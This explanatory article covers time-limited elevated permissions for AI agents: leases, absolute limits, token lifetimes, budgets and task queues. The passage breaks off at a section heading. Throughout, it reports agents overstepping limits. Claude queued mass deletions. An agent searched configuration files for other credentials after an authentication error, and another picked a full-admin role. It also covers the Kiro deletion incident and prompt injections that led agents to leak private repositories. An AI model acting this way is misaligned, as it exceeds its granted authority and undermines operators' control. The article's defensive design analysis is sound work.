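# Temporary elevated permissions for AI agents: time limits, task queues and what outlasts them

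## What is a temporary elevated permission, and why give one to an AI agent?

A temporary elevated permission is the right to take powerful actions on a computer system for one purpose and a limited time. The idea is much older than AI. On Unix systems, a program named sudo lets an ordinary user take on an administrator's rights for a particular task without keeping them afterwards. Organisations now make similar arrangements for AI agents that deploy software or maintain databases, sometimes when nobody is at a keyboard. The aim is to give the agent enough power for the job and very little at other times.

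### The parts of the arrangement

An AI agent is a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition that Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) borrow from the programmer Simon Willison in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. A tool is a program with defined inputs, such as one that writes a file or queries a database. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software, called the runtime, reads that text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next action. What an agent can do therefore depends on what its tools have permission to do.

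*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses "permission" to mean an operation paired with a resource, such as deleting rows in the orders table. A role is a named set of permissions, and an elevated role is one with permissions beyond those the agent normally holds. A grant is a decision to let a named agent do certain things. The credential is the token, key or certificate that the agent presents to use the grant, and the issuer is the service that approves grants and issues, renews and revokes credentials. The distinction between grant and credential matters because one can outlast the other. For example, a copy of the credential may still work after an administrator cancels the grant.

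The last part is the task queue, the stored list from which an agent or its workers take their next job. In the general architecture that Pirch and colleagues derive from existing agents, the runtime periodically checks this queue and scheduled jobs, so an agent can begin a task that somebody queued hours earlier.

An online shop might use an AI agent to maintain its database. Normally the agent can read performance figures but cannot change anything. During the shop's maintenance window, an agreed period for system changes from 02:00 to 04:00, the agent has an elevated role that lets it alter the production database. Its queue holds twelve tasks that average five minutes each, so doing them one after another takes 60 minutes. If nothing goes wrong, the agent finishes at 03:00 and keeps the elevated role for another hour without needing it.

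### One grant, from request to end

Just-in-time access is elevated permission that an issuer grants on request, for one purpose and a limited time. For the maintenance agent, it would work as follows.

Shortly before 02:00, the agent or the scheduler that starts it sends the issuer a request. A good request names the agent, the operations, the tables, the reason and the time period. A request for "administrator on the database" is quicker to write but gives the approver nothing to check.

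The next step is approval. According to Parkinson and colleagues, existing products for managing privileged access either grant elevated access automatically, require approval or refuse, depending on the role or the sensitivity of the resource. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes which agent is calling, from authorization, which establishes whether that agent may do this particular thing on somebody's behalf. The issuer has to settle both, and a valid token does not establish authorization.

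If the answer is yes, the issuer creates a credential that works only for the approved operations and only for a limited time. GitHub, the code-hosting service, already offers something similar. An application can obtain tokens that expire after one hour and work only on named repositories. A one-hour credential would cover half of the maintenance window, so the issuer would have to provide a second one at 03:00 under the same two-hour grant.

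While the elevated permission lasts, the runtime presents the credential with each tool call, and the database checks the credential against its access rules. Surapani and colleagues want a fresh authorization decision for every call, because a broad credential issued at the start would otherwise authorize all the later ones.

The grant ends when its time runs out, when the agent gives the role back early, or when the issuer withdraws it. The agent then returns to its default permissions. In Parkinson and colleagues' design, the issuer enforces this return whether or not the agent cooperates. Any workable arrangement needs that property, because a faulty or manipulated agent may not give the role back.

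### Why not leave the role in place?

The simplest alternative is standing privilege, where the agent holds the elevated role all the time. Nobody has to run an issuer, and no task fails at 02:30 because the agent lacks a permission. The argument against it goes back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires.

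Under standing privilege, the maintenance agent would hold its role for twenty-four hours to do one hour's work. It could still drop a table at two in the afternoon, while answering a question about a slow report. Coding assistants show the same problem in the breadth of their permissions. Parkinson and colleagues describe an assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of token and full repository rights. It can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach, but it needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues. The extra access increases the harm that a mistake, or anyone who can influence the agent, could do.

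People also hold permissions they don't need, and organisations have tolerated this. With agents, it is harder to grant only the permissions a task requires, partly because their needs change during the task. An agent diagnosing a failing build needs to read code, but once it has found the fault, it needs to edit the code too. Anyone who sets its permissions in advance must either grant more than it may need or interrupt it later to add them.

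Speed is another difficulty, because an agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds makes 720 in a two-hour window, far more than a colleague could follow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session inside the company in which its model Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the small units in which a computing cluster runs software. An automated check stopped Claude, which had also queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of processors.

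Agents also read text written by strangers, which has no real counterpart in older software. A language model receives both instructions and data as text and can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a field in a customer record, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case in which an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, because it lets an outsider with no rights of their own use the user's. How much the outsider can do depends on which permissions the agent holds when it reads the text.

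### Why not approve every step?

The opposite approach is to give the agent almost no permissions and have a person approve each action. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approved 93% of permission prompts from its coding agent, Claude Code. The figure comes from an Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which doesn't give a sample size or time period for it. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a figure of 97%.

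Most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve, so neither rate proves that people are careless. Anthropic reports a more informative experiment alongside the newer figure. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

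These numbers should be read with some caution because Anthropic published them to justify replacing human approval with its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing to lose in a test environment, and an engineer on a live database would probably review commands more carefully. Low stakes don't explain the decline within a session as easily, though the testers who reached fifty prompts may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic itself still recommends that a person review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include the shop's database.

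The same data suggest that people review a whole plan more critically than a single permission request. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, against 3% of individual permission requests, though some of those rejections will have been about taste rather than safety. Approving a just-in-time grant is also a decision about a whole piece of work. If each of the twelve maintenance tasks takes ten tool calls, approving every call means answering 120 prompts in the middle of the night, whereas the grant needs one decision, which somebody can make the afternoon before.

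### How narrow can a grant be?

When one decision covers a set of permissions, its quality depends on which permissions are in the set. Companies have mostly granted permissions by role, because working out a new set for every task takes too much staff time. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text that software can read. Noyan also tests the idea.

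Noyan's test uses 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments. Each task is labelled with the minimum permissions it needs, out of fifteen. Noyan weights the permissions 3, 2 or 1 by risk, so an agent with all fifteen has an exposure of 31. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict which permissions a task needs, and measured the results on the other 100. Limiting permissions by department removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, and adding the model's predictions raised that to 84.4%. Further rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending external email, made no measurable difference while the model was working.

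However, the combined system denied at least one necessary permission on 23% of tasks, and the exposure measure counts those wrongful denials as successes. Before the experiments, Noyan had set two requirements for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a necessary permission, and precision (the share of granted permissions that a task needs, averaged over the permission types) had to be at least 0.90. No setting met both. If the 23% rate carried over to the maintenance agent, two or three of its twelve tasks would stall each night until somebody added the missing permissions.

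All 600 tasks were also legitimate, so the evaluation did not measure performance under attack. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much access when an outsider has tampered with the task description. The experiment did not test how long grants should last. It supports narrower grants, but a narrow grant that never expires is still standing privilege.

### Three causes of overrun

An overrun is any use of an elevated role beyond its purpose or time limit. The cause can be an ordinary fault, an outsider who plants instructions, or an agent that exceeds its scope to reach its goal. In the database, all three may appear as an unexpected change made with a valid credential, but they need different fixes.

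Ordinary faults happen without anyone intending harm. A task hangs on a locked table, someone gives a role too many permissions, or the agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. These faults tend to recur under the same conditions, and engineers can find them by testing. Prompt injection involves an attacker who can choose when to strike and will try again with different wording, so passing tests gives less assurance against it.

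In the remaining case, the agent is trying to do its job but goes past what anyone allowed. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. In one example from its internal log, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials instead of asking. In another incident at Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic lists a model that pursues its own goals as a separate case, but the two belong together when designing permissions because in both the agent itself is looking for a way past the limit.

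Real incidents can be harder to classify. In December 2025, a disruption hit Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, after engineers let the company's AI coding tool Kiro make changes to a system. The Financial Times, as summarised by GeekWire, cited four people familiar with the matter who described a 13-hour interruption and said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". But Amazon says the event was brief and affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blames user error, specifically a "misconfigured role" that could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a person working by hand. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that, according to CNBC, the reference no longer appeared by the time staff were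 due to meet to discuss them.

Amazon described this as an ordinary fault, while the newspaper reported that an agent went further than its engineers expected. Both accounts can be true. Amazon is right that a role with too many permissions is dangerous whoever uses it. But a person usually has one course of action in mind, while an agent chooses among all the actions its permissions allow and does not reliably choose a modest one. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of eleven models over 544 scenarios, in which six of the models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

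Neither account establishes whether Kiro's role was temporary. Even if it was, a time limit would have done little to prevent a deletion within the permitted hours. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so a second person checks the approval, but this requirement doesn't set when the access ends.

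## What brings the permission to an end?

An elevated permission can end at a set time, when a session or job ends, when the agent decides to hand the role back, or when a budget runs out. The choice between these depends largely on who controls the event, because an agent that controls when its own permission ends can also postpone it.

### Five endings and who controls them

| Event | Who controls it | Main weakness |
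|---|---|---|
| Clock time | The issuer, which sets the time in advance | The permission lasts until then even if the work finishes early |
| End of a session | Usually the agent's runtime, which closes the session | A session can stay open long after the work is done |
| End of a job | Whatever program marks the job as complete | A job that hangs never ends |
| Early release | The agent | A faulty or manipulated agent may keep the role |
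| Exhausted budget | The issuer, which keeps the account, although the agent's requests determine how fast it empties | The budget can run out in the middle of a change |

In the online shop, a grant that expires at a fixed time lasts until 04:00 even when the agent finishes at 03:00. A grant that ends with the job would close an hour earlier in that case, but if the seventh task hangs on a locked table, it stays open until somebody notices. If the agent itself reports that the job is complete, ending the grant at that point is a form of early release. A scheduler that watches the process from outside gives a more reliable signal.

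A grant that ends on time can still be too broad. Parkinson and colleagues cite Koishybayev and colleagues (2022), who found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that build and test code on that site.

A session is a period of continuous use, such as the time between logging in and logging out. Parkinson and colleagues treat an agent's session as over only when the system discards the agent's context, the text the model is working from. In their design, the issuer opens a session when an owner starts a task, so the agent can't clear its own record by asking for a new one.

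These events work best together, with the permission ending at whichever comes first. Early release and job completion can then shorten a grant but not lengthen it. The time limit is the backstop because it is the only one of the five that doesn't depend on a report from the agent, a completion signal or a record of spending.

### Leases

A lease is a permission that expires at a set time unless the issuer renews it. The idea comes from file storage, where Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed in *Leases* that a computer's rights over a file should expire after a set time.

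Leases were designed for networks in which workstations kept local copies of files. The aim was to stop anyone from reading an outdated copy after somebody else had changed the original. The file server could require approval from every workstation with a copy before it accepted a change, but a workstation that had crashed would never respond. Under a lease of, say, ten seconds, the server accepts no change during that time without the holder's approval. If the holder doesn't respond, the server waits for the lease to expire and then accepts the change.

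A lease is useful for permissions because it ends without anyone having to send a withdrawal message, which could get lost or arrive late. The expiry time is already set, so the permission ends even if the network fails.

The server sets the length of the lease. The holder decides when to ask for an extension and may give the lease up early. Short leases mean more requests for extensions, so Gray and Cheriton measured the effect on server traffic, using a record of file traffic from recompiling a large program. A ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to 10% of its level without leases. Total server traffic was 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. The record came from a single workstation, so the percentages don't carry over to an agent on a database. But the burden of renewal looks small there too, since fifteen-minute leases over the shop's two-hour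 window would mean eight credentials a night.

In Gray and Cheriton's file storage system, the workstation checks its own lease and stops using its copy of a file when the time is up. Their guarantee doesn't cover a holder that misbehaves in arbitrary ways, as an agent may after a prompt injection. The database therefore has to check the expiry time itself.

The length of the term also matters after a crash. A restarted file server must still honour the leases it granted earlier, and the simplest way is to remember the longest term it ever grants and refuse changes for that long. Similarly, an issuer that loses its records has to assume that every credential it might have issued still works. If its longest credential lasts fifteen minutes, they will all have expired by the end of that time, but if it lasts twelve hours, administrators may have to replace keys by hand.

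### Renewal and the absolute limit

A lease that the issuer renews indefinitely amounts to standing privilege. Gray and Cheriton describe a mild version, in which a workstation saves time by renewing its leases before it needs them. When the workstation is idle, it keeps renewing leases for files nobody is reading. The same can happen when an agent's runtime automatically renews a credential every few minutes. The renewals show that the runtime is working, but not that the task still needs the role.

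The remedy is an absolute limit, the latest moment a grant can last to, however often the issuer renews it. At each renewal, the issuer calculates:

new expiry = min(now + lease length, absolute limit)

Suppose the shop uses fifteen-minute leases with an absolute limit of 04:00. If the agent's machine crashes at 02:20, five minutes after a renewal, the role lapses at 02:30. If the agent hangs while its runtime keeps renewing the lease, the role lasts until 04:00. The lease length controls how quickly the permission ends after a crash, and the absolute limit sets the latest time it can end.

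The time limit has to apply to the whole piece of work. If it applies only to one grant, the agent can let that grant expire at 04:00 and get another at 04:01 with a new limit. This can happen when each job in a queue triggers its own request. Any grant after the limit should need new approval from the person or policy that approved the original.

### Roles that follow a timetable

An organisation can also attach the schedule to the role itself. *TRBAC* (Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari, 2001) proposed roles that switch on and off at set times. One of its examples is a role for part-time staff that is available only on working days between 9 AM and 1 PM.

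The administrator can also link roles with triggers. In a hospital, the night nurses' role switches on whenever the night doctors' role does. The trainee nurses' role switches on two hours after the day nurses' role, because the day nurses may have urgent work until then. If one rule switches a role on at the same moment that another switches it off, the rule with the higher priority applies. If their priorities are equal, the role is switched off. A live instruction from the administrator has the highest priority by default, and it can apply to one person without affecting anyone else in the role.

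Triggers can contradict each other. Suppose one rule disables the reporting role whenever the maintenance role is enabled, and another disables the maintenance role whenever the reporting role is enabled. If requests for both roles arrive together, either could end up active, depending on which rule runs first. Bertino and colleagues avoid this by representing the rules as a graph that shows which events cause or block others. Their system rejects any set of rules whose graph has a loop with a blocking link in it, and they prove that every remaining set has exactly one outcome.

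For the shop, the timetable would enable the maintenance role at 02:00 and disable it at 04:00. In this model, enabling a role allows a user to activate it, and the system checks the timetable when the user asks to do so. An agent that activates the role at 03:50 passes that check. Disabling the role at 04:00 prevents new activations, but the rules for enabling don't by themselves end a session already under way. Joshi, Bertino and colleagues later noted in *A Generalized Temporal Role-Based Access Control Model* that the earlier model dealt only with enabling. Their extended model adds time constraints on activation.

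A timetable also fails differently from a lease. In Bertino and colleagues' prototype, a background program switches roles on and off at scheduled times. If the program isn't running when a role is due to end, the role stays on. A lease ends unless something renews it, so the same kind of failure leaves the agent with too little access. That is usually preferable, although it can interrupt legitimate work.

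### What happens when a maintenance window closes

AWS offers maintenance windows through Systems Manager, its service for administering large numbers of machines. According to AWS's *CreateMaintenanceWindow*, a window can last from 1 to 24 hours. The service starts no new tasks after a separate cutoff, which can be set from 0 to 23 hours before the window ends. In the documentation's example, a three-hour window opens at 3 PM with a one-hour cutoff, so no task can start after 5 PM.

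Both settings take whole hours, which is coarse for a short window. With a one-hour cutoff, the shop's agent couldn't start any tasks after 03:00, and one slow task would leave others undone. With a cutoff of zero, a five-minute task could start at 03:58 and still be running at 04:02.

Whether a running task stops at the cutoff depends on another setting and on the type of task. By default, AWS lets running tasks continue past the cutoff. Tasks of some types also keep starting new invocations (individual runs of the task) until the whole task is complete. A task that updates 200 machines, ten at a time, could therefore start updating new machines after the cutoff.

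The alternative setting, which has "cancel" in its name, doesn't guarantee that running tasks will stop. For three of the four task types, AWS starts no new invocations after the cutoff and lets the current ones finish. For the fourth, which runs commands directly on machines, AWS tries to cancel the command but doesn't guarantee that the underlying process will end. It then gives unfinished tasks the status "timed out", even though their processes may still be running.

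Cancelling the window by hand has a similar limit. AWS's *CancelMaintenanceWindowExecution* cancels tasks that haven't started but lets those in progress finish. The technical documentation supports the claim that the cutoff setting can prevent new work from starting. That is weaker than the claim in AWS's announcement (2021), which presented the setting as a way to ensure that disruptive tasks don't run outside the desired period.

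The permission is also separate from the window and its tasks. Tasks in a window act through a service role, which an administrator creates and selects when registering the task. AWS's *Troubleshooting maintenance windows* (2026) lists a fault in which somebody has deleted the role after creating the task, which is possible only because the role and the task exist independently. Closing the window doesn't delete the role. If the shop wants the agent's access to end with the window, it must also put the window's end time into the credential.

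### When the credential outlasts the grant

A 60-minute token issued at 03:55 works until 04:55. If the maintenance window and the grant both end at 04:00, the agent can still change the database for 55 minutes after that. Nobody has approved that extra time, which comes from a standard token lifetime that isn't tied to the window.

The issuer can prevent this by capping the token's life at the time left in the window:

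lifetime = min(standard lifetime, window end − now)

The standard token lifetime is 60 minutes. A token issued at 02:10, with 110 minutes left, gets the full 60 minutes, while one issued at 03:55, with 5 minutes left, lasts only 5 minutes.

Early renewal can also create an overhang, even if the agent makes its first request on time and every token has the normal lifetime. Suppose the agent receives a 60-minute token at 02:00 and, to avoid an interruption, renews five minutes before each expiry. It gets its second token at 02:55 and its third at 03:50. The third expires at 04:50. Without a cap, an overhang can last almost as long as a token's full lifetime.

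Some services issue tokens with a fixed lifetime, such as GitHub's one-hour tokens for applications. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a shorter lease requires either a way to cancel the token before it expires or a proxy that forwards the agent's requests and can stop doing so. If neither is available, the shop could stop issuing tokens after 03:00. No token would then outlast the window, but an agent whose token expired at 03:20 could do nothing for the rest of it.

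A credential can also expire before its grant does. The agent then has to request another credential, which takes time but gives it no extra access.

#### Clocks that disagree

Whether a permission expires on time depends on the clock used to check it. In Gray and Cheriton's system, a server clock that runs fast or a workstation clock that runs slow is dangerous, because the server may treat a lease as finished while the workstation is still using it. The opposite errors cause extra renewals but no inconsistency. To stay safe, the workstation subtracts the message delay and an allowance for clock error from the lease length the server gives it.

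When the permission is a credential, the database checks whether it has expired. If a token expires at 04:00 and the database's clock is two minutes slow, the database accepts it until 04:02. The issuer could instead send a duration, such as "valid for five minutes", so that the two clocks don't have to agree. But then an error in the issuer's clock matters. If that clock reads 03:53 at 03:55, the issuer calculates that seven minutes remain until 04:00, and the token again lasts until 04:02.

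The same kind of allowance fixes both cases:

lifetime = max(0, min(standard lifetime, window end − now − allowance))

With a two-minute allowance, a token issued at 03:55 by an accurate clock lasts three minutes. Even if the database's clock is two minutes slow, the token stops working by 04:00. The allowance has to be at least as large as the actual clock error, so somebody must monitor the clocks.

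### Budgets for access

A time limit controls how long an agent holds a permission, but not how many permissions it holds at once or how often it requests more. Surapani and colleagues list "aggregation bounds" as one of the main unresolved gaps in authorization for agents. A budget is one way to limit accumulation over time, and Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea through two decades of work on human employees.

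In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed measuring the risk of access to secret documents in tokens. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one document electronically for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, and people would receive new tokens each year. In 2008, Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi proposed a market in which employees could see what access would cost before buying it.

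The closest earlier design is budget-aware role-based access control, which Salim, Reid and colleagues published in 2013. Users paid for permissions from a budget that expired at the end of each round, and more powerful roles cost more. Access beyond a user's normal rights carried a price multiplier, which was infinite for combinations the organisation had forbidden. Users who ran out of budget faced an audit.

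Under these schemes, employees had to think about prices while doing their jobs, and they might use up their budget before a round ended so as not to lose it. Somebody also had to price every task. Parkinson and colleagues argue that agents remove some of these difficulties, because software can show an agent the price of every option without tiring it. But an agent doesn't fear an audit, so the issuer has to enforce the budget directly.

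### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues call their proposal elastic least privilege because an agent's permissions can stretch during a task and then return to normal. They set three boundaries.

The baseline is what the agent holds by default, without spending any of its budget. The envelope, which the agent's owner sets in advance, is the most the agent can obtain without a change of policy. The ceiling lists operations and combinations that the organisation's security staff forbid outright, such as combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside. The issuer checks every request against the ceiling before it considers the price, so it refuses a forbidden combination however large the agent's budget is. The check also counts permissions the agent held earlier in the session, because what the agent has read stays in its context.

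Any permission between the baseline and the envelope is granted as a lease. The design gives each type of permission a power score. In the paper's example scale, reading scores 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The maximum lease is 60 minutes divided by the score, so an agent can hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes, a write permission for up to 20, and an administrative permission for less than seven.

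#### How the price works

The agent pays for every minute it holds an elevated permission, whether or not it uses it. The charge per minute is:

cost rate = stiffness × sum of (hardening × power) over all elevated permissions

Stiffness raises the price of permissions as the session approaches a forbidden combination. If φ is the fraction of the combination already present, the stiffness is 1 / (1 − φ). In the three-element example above, it is 1.5 with one element present and 3 with two, and the issuer refuses the third. A permission that adds an element also raises the price of every permission the agent already holds.

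Hardening makes repeated requests more expensive. It starts at 1, and each earlier request adds an amount that fades over time:

hardening = 1 + 0.25 × sum of 2^(−minutes since each earlier request / 30)

The numbers 0.25 and 30 are the example's settings. A request made 30 minutes ago adds 0.125 to the multiplier, even if it was refused. The multiplier therefore rises quickly if an agent keeps asking, whether because of a bug or an injected instruction.

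The charges come out of a budget that refills at a constant rate up to a maximum. In the example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 per minute. The issuer accepts a request only if the budget, without refills, could cover ten minutes of all the elevated permissions the agent would then hold. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all of them. Sub-agents share their parent's budget, so an agent can't get more by creating them.

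A request that fits within the envelope and the ceiling but exceeds the budget goes to the owner. If the owner approves it, the issuer adds enough credit for those permissions, and the agent can spend that credit only on them. The agent can see the charge for each option, the charge for permissions it holds but isn't using, and why the issuer refused a request. It can return a permission at any time, which stops the charge.

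#### Fixing a build for 93 units

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the method with a coding agent that has to fix a failing build in a public repository. The example comes from a short simulation with settings chosen to make the behaviour visible, so its numbers are not evidence about how real agents behave.

The agent already reads public issues, which count as untrusted input, so stiffness starts at 1.5. At minute 40, it gets permission to read the code. With a power of 1, the permission uses 1.5 units per minute, or 9 units over the next six minutes.

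At minute 46, the agent has found the fault and asks for permission to write. Writing to a public repository adds a second element of the forbidden combination, which raises stiffness to 3. The earlier request raises the hardening multiplier on the write permission to about 1.22. The combined rate is now 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units per minute. At minute 52, the agent finishes and returns both permissions. Those six minutes add 84 units, bringing the task's total to 93.

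By comparison, an agent that asks for both permissions at the start and keeps them for 20 minutes incurs 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute, or 240 in total. It also holds write access for all 20 minutes, while the more careful agent holds it for six.

Most of that difference comes from releasing the permissions early. If the second agent also handed everything back after 12 minutes, it would be charged 144 units. Early release therefore accounts for 96 of the 147 units saved, and waiting to request write access accounts for the other 51. The saving depends mainly on the agent choosing to release its permissions early, and nobody has yet tested whether agents respond to these charges.

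#### When the budget ends the permission

In another part of the simulation, a malicious instruction in a public issue leads the agent to collect private code, and it requests access to one private repository per minute. By the eighth request, hardening has reached 2.97, and the total cost has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute. The ninth request goes to the owner, and the issuer adds later ones to the same message. The owner sees one request for 22 private repositories during a task meant to summarise issues, which is easier to recognise as wrong than 22 separate prompts.

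Just after minute 110, the budget runs out and the issuer withdraws all eight read permissions. The agent has held each one for 11 to 18 minutes, with 42 to 49 minutes left on its lease. The ceiling, not the budget, stops the agent from publishing the code, because it blocks the agent's requests for a way to send the code out.

A budget can also end legitimate work at a bad moment. At a spending rate of 12 units per minute, the issuer accepts a request with only 120 units in the budget. With a refill of 5 units per minute, those units last about 17 minutes, less than the 20-minute lease. A database change that needed the full 20 minutes would lose its permission partway through. An owner could avoid this by requiring enough budget for the whole lease before such a change begins.

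Small permissions have the opposite problem. Reading the code uses 1.5 units per minute, well below the refill rate. Even if the agent renewed the permission every hour, the hardening charge would raise that to only about 1.6. The agent could keep renewing without ever exhausting the budget, so the budget doesn't replace an absolute limit.

### What the budget guarantees

The design supports a mathematical bound on elevated access. Add up the power of all the elevated permissions the agent holds at each moment, and multiply by the time it holds them. Over any period, the total cannot exceed:

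starting budget + refill rate × length of the period + any credit the owner added

For a two-hour window that starts with a full budget and no added credit, the example settings give a bound of 600 + 5 × 120, or 1,200 units. Three write permissions held for the whole window would use 1,080 units, so the bound alone allows a lot of access. In practice, stiffness and hardening would exhaust the budget sooner, but Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that neither these multipliers nor the visible prices add a guarantee. Any budget that charges for permissions over time would give the same kind of bound, and the earlier system for human users already had one.

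The guarantee holds whatever the agent does, provided four assumptions are true. The agent must be able to act only through the issuer. The baseline must stay within the ceiling. Somebody must have correctly labelled which permissions involve untrusted input, sensitive data or outside effects. And credentials must expire with their leases, with early revocation taking effect within a known time. Until a revocation takes effect, the agent can exceed the bound by whatever access it still holds.

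Parkinson and colleagues consider the first assumption the most demanding. A tool may contain its own password or keep an old token, and the issuer can't charge for access it doesn't know about. In the shop, the agent could use a forgotten administrator password in a backup script to reach the database without being charged, and the account would show nothing unusual.

The budget also creates problems. An attacker who can influence the agent could use up the budget and block useful work. If access to a resource uses a lot of the budget, that may reveal that the resource is sensitive. The rule that counts earlier permissions in a session can prevent legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless an owner approves an exception. The weights are also a matter of judgment, and different weights would change how much access the same budget allows.

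Even if all the assumptions hold, the bound limits exposure but not harm. An agent can publish a customer list or delete a table within seconds of receiving permission, and those seconds would use very little of its budget. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations either forbid permissions whose misuse can't be undone or require separate approval for each use. For the shop, that would mean a person approves every deletion of a production table, even when the agent has an unexpired lease and plenty of budget left.

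## How can a task queue prolong the permission?

If an agent keeps its elevated role until its work is done, whoever can add work decides how long the role lasts. At the online shop, a manager might approve the maintenance role for twelve database tasks and set it to end when the queue is empty, expecting this to take an hour. But the queue stays open while the agent works, and monitoring software, colleagues and the agent itself may be able to add jobs to it. Each new job extends the role, even though nobody has changed the grant or copied a credential.

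### How long does the queue take to empty?

The agent finishes one task every five minutes, or 12 an hour. If 6 new tasks arrive each hour, the backlog shrinks by only 6 an hour, so the original 12 tasks' worth of backlog takes two hours to clear. For a queue that starts with n tasks, the formula is:

mean time to empty = n / (service rate − arrival rate)

| New tasks arrive | Arrivals per hour | Mean time to empty | Average end of a role that starts at 02:00 |
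|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 60 minutes | 03:00 |
| Every ten minutes | 6 | 120 minutes | 04:00 |
| Every six minutes | 10 | 360 minutes | 08:00 |
| Every five minutes | 12 | No finite mean | None |

Counting in batches gives the same answer. The agent finishes the original twelve tasks in the first 60 minutes, and six more arrive in that time. Those six take 30 minutes, while three more arrive, which take another 15. The sum of 60, 30, 15 and so on approaches 120 minutes. If a new task arrives every six minutes, each batch takes five-sixths as long as the one before, and the sum approaches 360 minutes. If one arrives every five minutes, every batch takes 60 minutes and the sum grows without limit.

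The formula assumes that a single worker handles every task and never pauses. Tasks take five minutes on average, and new ones arrive randomly at a steady average rate, however long the queue is. In practice, arrivals may slow down at night, or people may stop submitting tasks when they see a long backlog, and then the queue empties sooner. In the last row of the table, the queue still empties eventually, but a few nights run so long that the average time to empty is infinite.

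How long the role lasts also varies widely around these averages. If every task takes exactly five minutes, the standard deviation is about 35 minutes when a new task arrives every ten minutes, and nearly four hours when one arrives every six. A role that lasts two hours on average would therefore run past 04:00 on many nights.

Slow tasks have a larger effect when new tasks can join the queue. Suppose the database is busy and each task takes six minutes instead of five. With no new arrivals, the work takes 72 minutes instead of 60. With a new task every ten minutes, the mean time to finish rises from 120 minutes to 180.

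A queue can keep filling without anyone acting maliciously. Monitoring software may create a job for every slow query, and maintenance can itself slow queries down, which creates more jobs. Developers may learn that the night worker has permissions their own worker lacks and start sending it their jobs. Agents also create work for themselves. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from a non-profit foundation for software security, describes agents that schedule, queue and run tasks across sessions without direct human oversight. OWASP lists this as a way to exhaust computing resources, but it also prolongs any permission that lasts as long as the work.

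### Design faults that keep the role alive

#### Access that ends when the queue is empty

The calculation describes the simplest fault, in which the issuer waits for an empty queue while the queue accepts new jobs. A grace period makes the problem worse. Worker software often waits before shutting down in case more work arrives. If the role stays active during a fifteen-minute wait, one five-minute job every fifteen minutes keeps it active indefinitely, even though the agent is idle for two-thirds of the time. Someone who checked only the formula would expect the role to end promptly, because the arrival rate is far below the service rate.

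An administrator can find this fault by comparing each job's creation time with the approval time. Jobs created after the approval shouldn't be running under it. Another sign is a role that lasts longer on busy nights even though the approved work is the same. The issuer should count down the approved tasks instead of watching the queue, and an absolute limit should apply in any case.

#### Jobs that keep an old approval

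Some systems decide whether to allow a job when it enters the queue, and store that decision with the job. The worker then runs the job without checking the permission again. A job queued at 03:50 can therefore run at 04:20, even if the permission expired in between.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had a related flaw until March 2026. OpenClaw can queue actions for other devices that users connect to it, called nodes, and a policy lists the commands that may run on them. According to GitHub's public advisory *GHSA-WJ55-88GF-X564* (2026), OpenClaw did not check queued actions against the current policy when it delivered them. A command could therefore still run after an administrator removed it from the list, if it had been queued earlier. Version 2026.3.22 repeats the check at delivery, and the developers added an automated test for the case.

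The flaw was minor in OpenClaw itself. NIST's *CVE-2026-35648 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows a severity score of 2.3 out of 10 from the security company VulnCheck, based on a difficult attack with limited damage. In April 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125185 Incorrect authorization in OpenClaw* listed no public exploit. The same mistake would matter more in a worker that can delete production tables. It also applies directly to temporary roles, because the end of a maintenance window is a scheduled tightening of policy.

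If the logs record which policy version or grant the system used for each decision, it is easy to find an action that ran at 04:20 under a grant that ended at 04:00. To prevent such actions, the system should store a reference to the grant in each job instead of a "yes", and the worker should look up the grant before it starts the job. A long job can still lose its permission after that check, so the system may need to check again when the permission changes.

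#### Progress reports that renew the role

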